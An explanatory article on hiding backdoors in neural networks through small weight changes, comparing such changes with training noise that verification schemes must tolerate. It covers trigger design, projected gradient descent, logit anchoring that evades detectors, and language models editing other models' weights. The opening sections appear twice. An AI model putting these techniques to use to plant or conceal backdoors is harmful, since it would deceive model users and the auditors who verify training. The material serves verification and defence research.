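# Backdoors hidden in small weight changes, and whether training noise can conceal them

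## Backdoors, weight changes and training that never repeats exactly

A neural network turns an input into an output through long chains of multiplication and addition. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, which are set by training. A training program feeds the network examples in small batches. For each batch, it computes the gradient (the direction in which to adjust every weight to reduce the errors) and adjusts the weights slightly in that direction. It repeats this for thousands or millions of steps. The developer then releases a file of weights, often billions of them, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the model will do with every possible input. Someone can therefore hide a backdoor in the model, which is planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The trigger is usually a pattern in the input, but it can be another condition.

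Suppose an attacker has backdoored a road-sign classifier so that it labels any sign with a small yellow square in the corner "speed limit 80". The model correctly labels 9,500 of 10,000 ordinary test photographs, so its clean accuracy, the accuracy on inputs without the trigger, is 95%. A tester who knows the trigger pastes the yellow square onto 1,000 photographs of other signs, and the model labels 970 of them "speed limit 80". The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants, is therefore 97%. A model without the backdoor would mislabel a few of those photographs the same way, so the success rate should be reported alongside that baseline. The attacker wants a high success rate and unchanged clean accuracy, because most buyers will measure only clean accuracy.

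Attackers often plant backdoors by adding doctored examples to the training data. A few can be enough, as Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B*, their report on a language model built for outside auditing. But an attacker can also leave the data alone and edit the finished weights. An adversarial weight perturbation is a small change to the weights, found by an optimization procedure, that plants a backdoor. Searching the training data won't reveal it, because the only trace is the difference between the weights that training produced and the weights in the file.

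### Measuring the size of a weight change

The size of that gap depends on how we measure it. Suppose a model has four weights, w = (1, −1, 1, 1), and an attacker adds 0.1 to each. The L-infinity size of the change is the largest alteration to any single weight, here 0.1. The L2 size is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared alterations, here √(4 × 0.01) = 0.2. The relative L2 change divides this by the length of the original weights, √4 = 2, giving 0.1, or 10%.

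If the attacker instead adds 0.2 to the first weight and leaves the other three unchanged, the L2 size is still 0.2 and the relative L2 change still 10%, but the L-infinity size doubles. L2 size therefore does not distinguish the diffuse change to all four weights from the sparse change to one. The contrast is much larger with realistic numbers of weights. Moving each of n weights by ε gives an L2 size of ε√n, so a shift of 0.001 in each of a million weights has the same L2 size as a shift of 1 in a single weight.

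Two weight changes of the same length can also have very different effects. Suppose one unit of a network multiplies 10,000 inputs, each equal to 1, by their weights and adds up the results. Raising every weight by 0.001 raises the output by 10. If each weight instead moves up or down by 0.001 at random, most of the shifts cancel, and the output typically moves by about 0.1. Both changes have an L2 size of 0.1. An optimizer favors changes whose effects add up, while there is no particular reason to expect this of rounding errors.

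### Why the same training gives different weights

If training were exactly repeatable, anyone with the recipe could run it again and compare the two files, and none of this measuring would be needed. Training usually isn't exactly repeatable, and the first reason is the way computers add numbers.

Computers store numbers in floating point, a format with a fixed number of bits, so they round the result of nearly every operation. On a calculator that keeps three significant digits, adding 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because 100.4 rounds down to 100 both times. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, meaning that the order of the additions can change the result. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives an example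 in 32-bit arithmetic, where 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 add up to 0.2 in that order, but swapping the last two numbers makes the total about 0.000000015 higher.

Changing the order in which numbers are added tends to change the total more when the list is longer. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) shuffled lists of more precise 64-bit numbers. The total changed by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ for a list of 100 and by as much as 4 × 10⁻¹³ for a list of a million.

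The order of addition varies because graphics processors (GPUs), which are usually used for training, are built for speed. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of threads. If each thread adds its share to the total as soon as it finishes, the order depends on timing and can change from one run to the next. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese language model, identifies varying accumulation order, often caused by such "atomic" additions, as the typical source of nondeterminism in training. Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work, usually gives the same result each time on a single device. But different GPU designs may use different routines for it, and so add in a different order, as *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026), Möller, Imgrund and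 colleagues show the effect with a 100-by-100 matrix whose entries are all 0.01. The squares of the entries sum to exactly 1, but computing the sum through a matrix multiplication gave 0.99999994 on an Nvidia A100 and 0.99999905 on an H100. The same group then built backdoors that exploit such differences.

People easily confuse determinism with bitwise reproducibility. Donaghy and colleagues reserve the first term for getting the same result every time on the same machine, and the second for getting the same bits on different hardware. Common training software offers a deterministic mode, but it runs more slowly. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) reports a slowdown of roughly 15% for one widely used GPU library, though some operations slow down much more. Deterministic mode does not help a verifier who has a different GPU.

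### Replay error, run-to-run noise and seed variation

How far apart two honest computations end up depends on how much they share and on how long they run.

Replay error is the difference between a trainer's result and the result someone gets by loading a saved checkpoint (a copy of the weights partway through training) and repeating a few steps on the same batches. The two results differ only because of rounding, which has had little time to build up. *DASH* (2026), a paper on faster deterministic training, gives a rough idea of how large rounding differences are before they build up. Ten repeats of the same gradient computation differed by on the order of 10⁻⁴ with ordinary routines and not at all with deterministic ones.

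Run-to-run noise is the difference between the final weights of two complete honest runs with the same code, data, data order and seed (the number that starts the random-number generator). The same rounding causes it, but each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so a tiny discrepancy slightly changes the next gradient, which changes the next weights, and so on until training ends.

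Summers and Dinneen measured this growth by training a small image classifier twice with everything held fixed, except that before the second run they changed one weight by the smallest amount the number format allows. The two models differed in accuracy by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. Both finished at about 90% accuracy, with different weights. Rounding on a GPU is enough to start this process without a deliberate change. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) fixed both the starting weights and the order of the batches. On ordinary processors, repeated runs still had identical weights after 10,000 steps. On GPUs, the weights differed within 100 steps, and the finished models disagreed on 3.7% of test images. Shanmugavelu and colleagues trained 1,000 copies of a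 small network in which the order of calculation could vary in only one operation, and got 1,000 different sets of weights, all about equally good.

Run-to-run noise is not simply the replay error multiplied by the number of steps. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a network during training, disturbed one copy once, and then trained both with all other randomness removed. Changing a single weight at the start reliably made the two diverge, whereas similarly small disturbances made only 0.5% of the way through had much less effect. The L2 distance between the copies grew during training, but not at the exponential rate that a simple model of a chaotic system predicts. Summers and Dinneen found that sensitivity faded far more slowly. When they switched noise on only after 50 of 500 passes through the data, the final accuracies still varied nearly as much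 as when the noise was present from the start. I think the two results are compatible only because the experiments differ.

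## Backdoors, weight changes and training that never repeats exactly

A neural network turns an input into an output through long chains of multiplication and addition, and the numbers it multiplies by are its weights. To set the weights, a training program feeds the network examples in small batches. For each batch, it computes the gradient, which is the direction to adjust every weight to reduce the errors, and changes the weights accordingly. It repeats this for thousands or millions of steps. The developer then releases a file of weights, often billions of them, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the model will do with every possible input. This makes it possible to hide a backdoor, which is behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The trigger is usually a pattern in the input, but it can be another condition.

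Suppose an attacker has made a road-sign classifier label any sign with a small yellow square in the corner as "speed limit 80". The model correctly labels 9,500 of 10,000 ordinary test photographs, so its clean accuracy, the accuracy on inputs without the trigger, is 95%. A tester who knows the trigger pastes the yellow square onto 1,000 photographs of other signs, and the model labels 970 of them "speed limit 80". The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants, is therefore 97%. A model without the backdoor would also give a few of these photographs that label, so the attack success rate should be compared with that baseline. The attacker wants a high success rate, but also wants clean accuracy to stay unchanged, because most buyers will measure nothing else.

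Attackers often plant backdoors by adding doctored examples to the training data. A few can be enough, as Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B*, their report on a language model designed for outside auditing. But an attacker can also leave the data alone and edit the finished weights. An adversarial weight perturbation is a small change to the weights, found by an optimization procedure, that plants a backdoor. Searching the training data won't reveal it, and the only trace is the difference between the weights that training produced and the weights in the file.

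### Measuring the size of a weight change

We can measure that gap in several ways, and the results can differ. Suppose a model has four weights, w = (1, −1, 1, 1), and an attacker adds 0.1 to each. The L-infinity size of the change is the largest alteration to any single weight, here 0.1. The L2 size is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, here √(4 × 0.01) = 0.2. The relative L2 change divides this by the length of the original weights, √4 = 2, giving 0.1, or 10%.

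Suppose the attacker instead adds 0.2 to the first weight and leaves the other three alone. The L2 size is still 0.2 and the relative L2 change is still 10%, but the L-infinity size has doubled. L2 size therefore does not distinguish a diffuse change to all four weights from a sparse change to one. The contrast is much greater with realistic numbers of weights. Moving each of n weights by ε gives an L2 size of ε√n, so a shift of 0.001 in each of a million weights has the same L2 size as a shift of 1 in a single weight.

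Two weight changes of the same L2 size can have very different effects. Suppose one unit of a network multiplies 10,000 inputs, each equal to 1, by their weights and adds up the results. Raising every weight by 0.001 raises the output by 10. If a coin toss decides whether each weight rises or falls by 0.001, most of the shifts cancel and the output typically moves by only about 0.1. Both changes have an L2 size of 0.1. Optimization finds changes whose effects add up, but there is no particular reason for rounding errors to do so.

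### Why the same training gives different weights

These measurements matter mainly because training is not usually exactly repeatable. If it were, anyone with the recipe could run it again and compare the two files. Runs differ partly because floating-point addition can give slightly different results when the numbers are added in a different order.

Computers usually store non-integer numbers in floating point, a format with a fixed number of bits, so they round the result of nearly every operation. The order of additions can therefore change the total. If a calculator keeps three significant digits, adding 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because 100.4 rounds down to 100 both times. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101. Because the grouping affects the result, floating-point addition is not associative. *Optimistic Verifiable Training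 by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives an example in 32-bit arithmetic. Adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in that order gives 0.2, but swapping the last two gives a total about 0.000000015 higher.

Reordering a sum changes the total more when the list is longer. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) shuffled lists of more precise 64-bit numbers. The total changed by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ for a list of 100 and by as much as 4 × 10⁻¹³ for a list of a million.

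The order of addition varies because hardware designers put speed first. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among thousands of threads. If each thread adds its share to the total as soon as it finishes, the order depends on timing and can change between runs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese language model, names varying accumulation order, often from such "atomic" additions, as the typical source of nondeterminism in training. Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the computation, usually gives the same result each time on a single device. But different GPU designs may use different routines for it and so add in different orders, as *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) use matrix multiplication to sum the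 squares of the entries in a 100-by-100 matrix where every entry is 0.01. The exact answer is 1, but an Nvidia A100 gave 0.99999994 and an H100 gave 0.99999905. The group then built backdoors that exploit such differences.

Donaghy and colleagues therefore use "determinism" only for getting the same result every time on the same machine, and "bitwise reproducibility" for getting the same bits on different hardware. Common training software offers a deterministic mode, but it slows training. The slowdown is roughly 15% for one widely used GPU library, according to Summers and Dinneen (2021) in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, and much greater for some operations. Deterministic mode also does little to help a verifier reproduce the result on a different GPU.

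### Replay error, run-to-run noise and seed variation

How far apart two honest computations end up depends on how much they share and on how long they run.

Replay error is the difference that remains when someone loads a saved checkpoint (a copy of the weights partway through training), repeats a few steps on the same batches, and compares the result with the trainer's own. It comes only from rounding, which has little time to build up over a few steps. *DASH* (2026), a paper on faster deterministic training, gives a rough idea of the rounding differences that cause this error. Repeats of an identical gradient computation differed by roughly 10⁻⁴ with ordinary routines and not at all with deterministic ones.

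Run-to-run noise is the difference between the final weights of two complete honest runs with the same code, data, data order and seed (the number that starts the random-number generator). It comes from the same rounding, but each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so a tiny discrepancy slightly changes the next gradient, then the next weights, and so on until training ends.

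Summers and Dinneen trained a small image classifier twice with everything held fixed, except that before the second run they changed one weight by the smallest amount the number format allows. The two models' accuracy differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data, 2.33 after two, and 10.42 after three. Both ended at about 90% accuracy, with different weights.

Rounding differences on a GPU can alone make training runs diverge. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) fixed both the starting weights and the order of the batches. On CPUs, repeated runs had identical weights after 10,000 steps. On GPUs, the weights differed within 100 steps, and the finished models disagreed on 3.7% of test images. Shanmugavelu and colleagues trained 1,000 copies of a small network in which the order of calculation could vary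 in only one operation, and got 1,000 different sets of weights with similar losses.

The run-to-run noise of a particular training recipe has to be measured, because it isn't simply the replay error multiplied by the number of steps. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a network during training, disturbed one copy once, and then trained both with all other randomness removed. Changing a single weight at the very start reliably made the copies diverge, but the same small disturbances 0.5% of the way through had much less effect. The L2 distance between the copies grew over training, but not at the exponential rate that a simple model of an unstable system predicts. Summers and Dinneen found that sensitivity faded far more slowly. When they introduced noise only after 50 of 500 passes through the data, the final accuracies still varied nearly as much as when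 it was present from the start. The difference in method may explain this, since Kwok and colleagues disturbed the network only once, while Summers and Dinneen let the noise continue through every remaining step, as rounding on a GPU does.

Seed variation is the difference between honest runs that use different random numbers to set the initial weights, the order of batches, or both. It is normally by far the largest source of difference in weights. Two independent random vectors with very many entries are almost perpendicular, so two runs with different initial weights are already at a relative L2 distance of about √2, or 1.4, before training. Seed variation and GPU noise differ less in their effects on predictions. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found disagreement on about 8% of images when both starting weights and batch order varied, roughly twice the figure for GPU noise. Summers and Dinneen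 found 10.7% disagreement with new starting weights and 10.5% with GPU-library noise alone, so repeating a run with the same seed can change a model's predictions about as much as using a new seed.

### The tolerance check

A verifier who repeats a computation must therefore allow for some difference. Write W for the weights the trainer released, W′ for the weights the verifier recomputed, d for a measure of distance such as L2, and δ for a threshold. The tolerance check is then:

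accept if d(W, W′) ≤ δ, and otherwise reject.

Hengrui Jia and colleagues built a verification scheme on this rule in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). The verifier applies the rule to short stretches between checkpoints instead of to a whole run. They advise calibrating δ beforehand, because the right value depends on the hardware, the model, the data and the number of steps between checkpoints. *On the Fundamental Limits of Formally (Dis)Proving Robustness in Proof-of-Learning* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) places δ above the replay error and far below the distance between separately trained models.

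The verifier can make a false rejection, where noise pushes honest work over δ, or a false acceptance, where tampered work stays within δ and passes. Lowering the threshold makes false rejections more common, and raising it makes false acceptances more common. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) reports both errors. It divides the replay error by the distance the weights travelled during the stretch, so a score of 1 means the error is as large as that distance. It sets δ at ten times the worst score in the verifier's own honest run. On a small image network, the thresholds ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, and about 3% of honest runs still failed. A stretch in which the trainer had computed only 35 of 50 steps scored 0.58 and passed, because δ for that verifier was 0.65.

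Better calibration would help, but it is limited at present. Fang and colleagues prove that a smallest sufficient threshold exists for any desired rate of accepting honest steps. Finding it would require an exact description of how training noise behaves, which nobody has. They also stress that an L2 threshold limits how far the recomputed step may lie from the claimed one, but not in which direction, so an attacker can aim for a harmful direction within the permitted distance.

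A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash. Comparing hashes is the right way to confirm that a downloaded copy matches the published original, but it is useless for comparing released weights with recomputed ones that legitimately differ. An honest model and a backdoored model both fail the comparison, and the mismatch doesn't show whether the weights differ only in the last bit or were replaced entirely.

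Training ordinarily doesn't repeat exactly, but some developers have removed the differences between runs. Srivastava and colleagues have the trainer record how certain intermediate results were rounded, so that an auditor on another type of GPU can round them the same way. They used this method to reproduce the training of two mid-sized models exactly across three GPU types. Donaghy and colleagues fixed the order of every operation in training Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, and published a hash for each step. Their run cost about five times as much as one with optimized standard software. An exact match proves only that the trainer followed the declared recipe, so it would not reveal a backdoor in the declared data.

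### Who attacks, and what the verifier holds

The attacker may be the trainer, such as a company that trains models for paying clients. A trainer controls the data, the code, the seeds and the records, and can tamper during training or after it. A host, who stores the model or runs it for others, can edit the finished weights. Someone else may also alter the file on its way to the user; Möller and colleagues mention supply-chain attacks and doctored uploads to public model libraries. A trustworthy hash of the original is enough to detect an altered file. But if the trainer is the suspect, or no trustworthy original exists, the verifier has to recompute the reference weights, and the tolerance becomes the weak point.

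Srivastava and colleagues divide the other side into a client who has doubts about a model, an auditor with enough computing power to repeat the training, and a judge who can repeat only a small piece of it, perhaps a single pass through the data, to settle a dispute. What these people can check depends on what they hold:

- With the data, code and seeds they can repeat the whole run, and must tolerate run-to-run noise.
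- With saved checkpoints and a record of the batches as well, they can repeat short stretches and need to tolerate only replay error.
- Without the seeds or checkpoints they face seed variation, and comparing weights is close to pointless.
- With the released file alone they can only test the model's behaviour, and without the trigger such tests measure clean accuracy.

A trainer could complete an honest run, add a small weight change that carries a backdoor, and release the result. A verifier who repeats the run will find that the two sets of weights differ, but they would have differed without the backdoor too. Whether the verifier can notice the backdoor depends on whether the smallest weight change that gives a working backdoor is ever smaller than the difference the verifier has to accept between honest runs.

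## Training a backdoor within a fixed distance of the clean weights

Garg, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, asked how little an attacker has to change a finished model to plant a backdoor in it. Earlier attackers had mostly trained the backdoored model from scratch, so it had no reason to end up near any particular set of weights. Garg and colleagues started from the clean model and let each weight move only a fixed distance. They named the result an adversarial weight perturbation, by analogy with the barely visible changes to an image that make a classifier err. (The phrase already had another use, for a way of making networks more robust, as Fu, Kiourti and Li (2022) mention in *Dormant Neural Trojans*.)

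The assumed attacker downloads a public model, plants the backdoor and puts the altered file online, either on a phishing site or on the original site after breaking into it.

### The two-part loss and the limit on each weight

Training minimizes a loss, a number that is high when the model's answers are wrong. Garg and colleagues wrote a loss with one part for each thing the attacker wants. Call the clean model M, the backdoored model M′, and the attacker's chosen label the target. For an input x, the loss is:

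- with the trigger: CE(M′(x), target)
- without the trigger: λ × CE(M′(x), M(x))

CE is cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the wanted answer. On ordinary inputs the wanted answer is the clean model's output, so M′ learns to copy M's mistakes as well as its correct answers. λ sets how much this copying matters relative to the backdoor. Garg and colleagues used λ = 1 for their main results. When they varied it from 0.001 to 1,000 on a classifier of film reviews, higher values brought clean accuracy closer to the original but made the backdoor less reliable.

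They trained on the original training set plus a triggered copy of every example, labelled with the target. Ordinary gradient descent could move the weights any distance, so after each step they applied a projection, which returns any weight that has moved more than ε from its original value to the edge of the permitted range. If a weight started at 0.300 and ε is 0.005, a step that takes it to 0.307 ends at 0.305. This procedure is projected gradient descent, which other researchers had already used to find adversarial images.

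The limit applies to the L-infinity norm of the change, so every weight can change by the full limit. This favors a diffuse change over a sparse one.

### What the backdoor cost on images and text

The main image test used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. The trigger was a 5-by-5 patch of pixels in the lower right corner, set to zero, and the target class was "dog". Garg and colleagues attacked three versions of ResNet, a common type of image classifier, with 20, 32 and 56 layers. They measured the attack's success rate over all test images, including those of dogs, so a model unaffected by the trigger would score about 10%.

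| Network | ε | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success rate | Relative L2 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 0.002 | 91.48% | 86.82% | 18.11% | 1.76% |
| ResNet-20 | 0.005 | 91.48% | 87.27% | 90.62% | 4.20% |
| ResNet-20 | 0.01 | 91.48% | 89.76% | 99.78% | 6.88% |
| ResNet-20 | no limit | 91.48% | 90.21% | 99.98% | 9.14% |
| ResNet-32 | 0.005 | 92.34% | 90.43% | 99.42% | 4.80% |
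| ResNet-56 | 0.002 | 93.27% | 89.34% | 75.39% | 2.90% |
| ResNet-56 | 0.005 | 93.27% | 91.95% | 99.92% | 5.65% |
| ResNet-56 | no limit | 93.27% | 92.89% | 99.99% | 13.02% |

For ResNet-20, the backdoor barely works at ε = 0.002 and mostly works at 0.005. Between these settings, ε increases by a factor of 2.5 and the relative L2 change by a factor of 2.4, which suggests that most of the weights are at the limit. The change is 6.88% at ε = 0.01 and 9.14% with no limit, so a limit of 0.01 constrains the optimizer only slightly.

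The deeper networks were easier to attack at the same ε, probably because they have more weights, and many small shifts can add up to a large effect on the output. This suggests that a limit on how much each weight can change may not protect a large model, although three small networks are weak evidence for a trend.

The tightest limits also made the attack easier to notice. ResNet-20 lost 4.21 percentage points of clean accuracy at ε = 0.005, and a buyer who knew the advertised figure could detect that drop with an ordinary test set. ResNet-56 lost only 1.32 points. Loosening the limit recovered most of the accuracy, so an attacker who stays closer to the original weights has to accept a larger loss of clean accuracy.

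Text classifiers needed smaller changes. In one experiment, a small convolutional network sorted sentences into subjective and objective ones, and the trigger was the word "trigger" at the start of a sentence. At ε = 0.01 the attack succeeded every time, clean accuracy went from 88.01% to 88.49%, and the relative L2 change was 0.47%. On film reviews, the same network and ε gave 92.48% success, but clean accuracy fell from 79.96% to 75.77%. Garg and colleagues suspect that text was easier because these tasks have two classes instead of ten. They didn't test this, and the networks differ too. With two classes, a model that ignores the trigger already has an attack success rate of about 50%.

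One of their motives was that rounding might conceal such a change. They give the example of a weight of 1.49 × 10⁻⁸, which has an error of about 33% when saved in 8-bit instead of 16-bit precision. That error is only about 5 × 10⁻⁹, a million times smaller than ε = 0.005. Coarser compression could conceal larger changes. The largest weight in their ResNet-20 must be about 2.2, since 0.005 is 0.23% of it. Spacing 256 levels evenly from −2.2 to 2.2 would leave gaps of 0.017, so rounding could move a weight by almost 0.009. Practical schemes usually scale each layer separately and round more finely than this. In any case, a verifier who compares the uncompressed weights doesn't have to accept compression error.

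### Ordinary fine-tuning already ends nearby

The projection may not even be necessary. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency*, fine-tuned clean models on a mixture of ordinary and triggered examples, with no limit on the weights, and found that they nearly always stayed close to where they began. (Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model.)

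The clearest comparison used a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, with the full training data. The backdoored model trained from the clean weights ended at an L2 distance of 2.109 from them, while the one trained from random weights ended 44.10 away. The two models had similar scores, with attack success of 99.35% and 99.57% and clean accuracy of 94.79% and 94.74%, respectively. Adding a penalty on distance when training from the clean weights reduced the distance to 1.096, with 98.21% attack success.

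Why is there a backdoored model so close by? Zhang and colleagues answer with an approximation that holds near the clean weights. It needs four quantities:

- δ is the weight change.
- g* is the gradient of the loss on triggered inputs, measured at the clean weights.
- H is the Hessian of the clean loss, a matrix that describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction.
- |ΔL*| is how far the loss on triggered inputs has to fall before the backdoor works.

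They assume that the clean weights sit at a minimum of the clean loss, so its gradient there is zero. Now mix in triggered examples, in a ratio η to the clean ones. The triggered examples pull the weights away, and the curvature of the clean loss pulls them back. The two balance where Hδ + ηg* ≈ 0, which gives δ ≈ −ηH⁻¹g*. The H⁻¹ in this formula stretches the change along directions where the clean loss is flat, and moving along those does little harm to clean accuracy. A larger η gives a longer change, and the attacker needs only enough to lower the triggered loss by |ΔL*|. So a working backdoor exists with

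‖δ‖₂ ≤ (|ΔL*| + o(1)) / (‖g*‖ × cos(g*, H⁻¹g*)),

where ‖ ‖ means Euclidean length, cos is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, and o(1) is a correction that vanishes as the change gets smaller. If the triggered loss has to fall by 2, the gradient has length 10 and the cosine is 0.5, the bound is about 2 / (10 × 0.5) = 0.4.

A small weight change is therefore enough when the triggered loss is steep and moving in its steepest direction barely changes the clean loss. For a simple linear classifier, Zhang and colleagues show that both conditions hold if the trigger is strong and sits where ordinary inputs hardly vary, such as a blank corner of a picture or a rare word. Attackers already tend to choose such triggers.

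The argument helps explain why the change in a deep network might be small, but it can't by itself guarantee this because it relies on an approximation that is accurate only for small changes. The measured distances are stronger evidence. The bound also doesn't give the smallest possible change. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) derives exact formulas for that under stricter assumptions.

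Training also has to find the nearby solution. Zhang and colleagues rely on two earlier results, which show that the time gradient descent takes to reach a minimum grows roughly exponentially with its distance, and that leaving a deep, flat basin takes very long. A model that starts from clean weights therefore reaches the nearby backdoored solution early and tends to stay there.

### Logit anchoring, detection and removal

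Two models can have the same accuracy and still get different images wrong. A user who kept some of the original model's answers could notice this, so Zhang and colleagues tried to hold the answers themselves in place. Before a classifier reports probabilities, it computes a score for each class, called a logit. Their anchoring loss adds up the squared changes in these scores:

L_anchor(x) = Σᵢ (sᵢ(θ + δ, x) − sᵢ(θ, x))²,

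where θ stands for the clean weights and sᵢ for the score of class i. The attacker minimizes a weighted average of this loss on clean data and the ordinary loss on the clean and triggered data together. Garg and colleagues had also asked the new model to imitate the old one, but only in its predictions. Anchoring penalizes a shift in any score, including those of classes that the model ranks low.

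With only 640 training images, plain fine-tuning gave the ResNet-34 97.63% attack success and 93.58% clean accuracy, against 94.72% for the clean model. Anchoring gave 97.28% attack success and 94.41% clean accuracy, and cut the average squared change in the logits from 1.387 to 0.356.

With the full training data, the anchored model ended slightly farther from the clean weights than the plain one (2.233 versus 2.109), but its logits were much closer to the original model's (0.371 versus 0.998). Distance in weights is therefore a poor measure of how much a model's ordinary behaviour has changed, even between backdoored versions of the same network trained on the same data.

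Zhang and colleagues then ran two published detectors on CIFAR-10 models. One feeds the model images of random noise, on which backdoored models tend to be overconfident. It easily detected the backdoored model trained from scratch, but neither of the two fine-tuned from clean weights. The other searches for a single pattern that pushes many images toward the target label. With this detector, the model trained from scratch was the easiest to detect and the anchored model was the hardest.

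The three models ranked in the same order when the defender fine-tuned them on 2,000 images, which removed the backdoor completely from the model trained from scratch, partly from the plain fine-tuned model, and not from the anchored one. A stronger method, neural attention distillation, removed it almost completely from all three. It trains the suspect model to imitate the internal activity of a separate clean model, which the defender must already have.

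Both detectors examine only the suspect model. Someone who also has the clean weights can examine the change between the two, and the direction of that change may reveal a backdoor even if its size doesn't. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) repeatedly fine-tuned a language model with 270 million weights, sometimes adding a backdoor that redirects web requests in generated code to another host. A script turned each weight change into a one-page list of the words it affected most. A second language model, given only that page, flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones.

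In the example Bulut prints, the revealing entry scored 9.9, within the range of 5.8 to 14.2 for the top entries of clean models. Only the word itself was suspicious, because it was "invalid" instead of the "test" that ended every host name. The method found none of 48 backdoors in another common kind of fine-tuning, which adds small matrices to the model. Bulut did not test the method against an attacker who knew about it.

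### Small compared with replay error or with seed variation

Whether a 4.20% change is small depends on which difference from honest training we compare it with. *Proof-of-Learning* reports distances for the same type of network on the same data, ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. Two independently trained models were 71.43 apart in L2 distance, with a cosine similarity of 0.17. If their weight vectors have the same length r, then 71.43 = r√(2 × 0.83), so r is about 55 and the relative L2 distance is about 129%. Replaying a single training step gave an error of about 0.001 of the distance between independent models, or roughly 0.07.

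| Difference between two ResNet-20 models | L2 distance | Relative L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of one training step | about 0.07 | about 0.13% |
| Backdoor at ε = 0.002 (18% success) | about 1.0 | 1.76% |
| Backdoor at ε = 0.005 (91% success) | about 2.3 | 4.20% |
| Backdoor with no limit (almost 100% success) | about 5.1 | 9.14% |
| Independent training runs | 71.43 | about 129% |

The percentages for the backdoors come from Garg and colleagues. Converting them into distances assumes that their clean ResNet-20 also had an L2 norm of about 55. That seems reasonable because 4.20% of 55 is 2.3, which is within the limit of 2.6 for moving each of the network's roughly 270,000 weights by at most 0.005.

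The backdoor at ε = 0.005 is therefore about thirty times as large as the replay error and about a thirtieth of the seed variation. A verifier who replays the last step from a saved checkpoint, with a threshold just above the replay error, would reject the file if someone had added this change after that step. But if the verifier knows only that two honestly trained models can be 71 apart, a distance of 2.3 gives no reason to object, and any threshold above about 3% of 71 would let this backdoor through.

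Zhang and colleagues' figures show a similar pattern for seed variation. Fine-tuning in their backdoor moved the weights a distance of 2.109, about a twentieth of the 44.10 between the clean model and the one they trained from random weights.

Replay error varies much more from one study to the next. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) replayed single training steps of four small networks and reported the largest L2 error for each. With ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, no error was above about 10⁻⁶. The largest error was 5.97 × 10⁻⁴, for an image network with 5.7 million weights trained partly in bfloat16, a less precise 16-bit format. In one test, repeating a step on a different GPU model raised the error about tenfold.

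These errors are far below the 0.07 from *Proof-of-Learning*. The networks and software differ, but by any of these figures, a trained backdoor changes the weights too much to be mistaken for the rounding error of one step. The smallest change that Zhang and colleagues report is 0.879, with a 93.48% success rate, and it is more than a thousand times the bfloat16 error.

### Language models, and what nobody has measured

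Recent work on language models has produced even smaller percentages with a different method. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a language model edit other models' weights directly, without gradients. The edited models had between 0.8 billion and 3 billion weights and classified reviews as positive or negative. The backdoor made them classify positive reviews as negative when the symbol § stood alone at the end of the prompt.

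Seventeen of 18 attempts produced a dense edit, usually to one weight matrix in the last layer. Ten of these edits changed the edited matrix by less than 1%. The smallest changed it by 0.29% and flipped the classification of 92% of positive reviews of the kind used to make the edit. Another changed 22.47 million weights by 0.54% overall and flipped the classification of all such reviews, while clean accuracy rose by 0.24 percentage points.

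These percentages are relative to the edited matrix, whereas those of Garg and colleagues are relative to the whole network. The matrix in the last example holds under 1% of the model's 3 billion weights. If its weights are of typical size, the change is roughly 0.05% of the length of the whole weight vector. That is below ResNet-20's replay error of 0.13%, but the comparison means little until someone measures the language model's replay error.

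Training a backdoor into a model usually changes nearly all of its weights. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) found that full training on poisoned data altered 99.84% of a model's weights, while three direct edits altered between 0.02% and 0.11%. These percentages don't measure how far the weights moved, however, and retraining on clean data would also alter nearly all of them.

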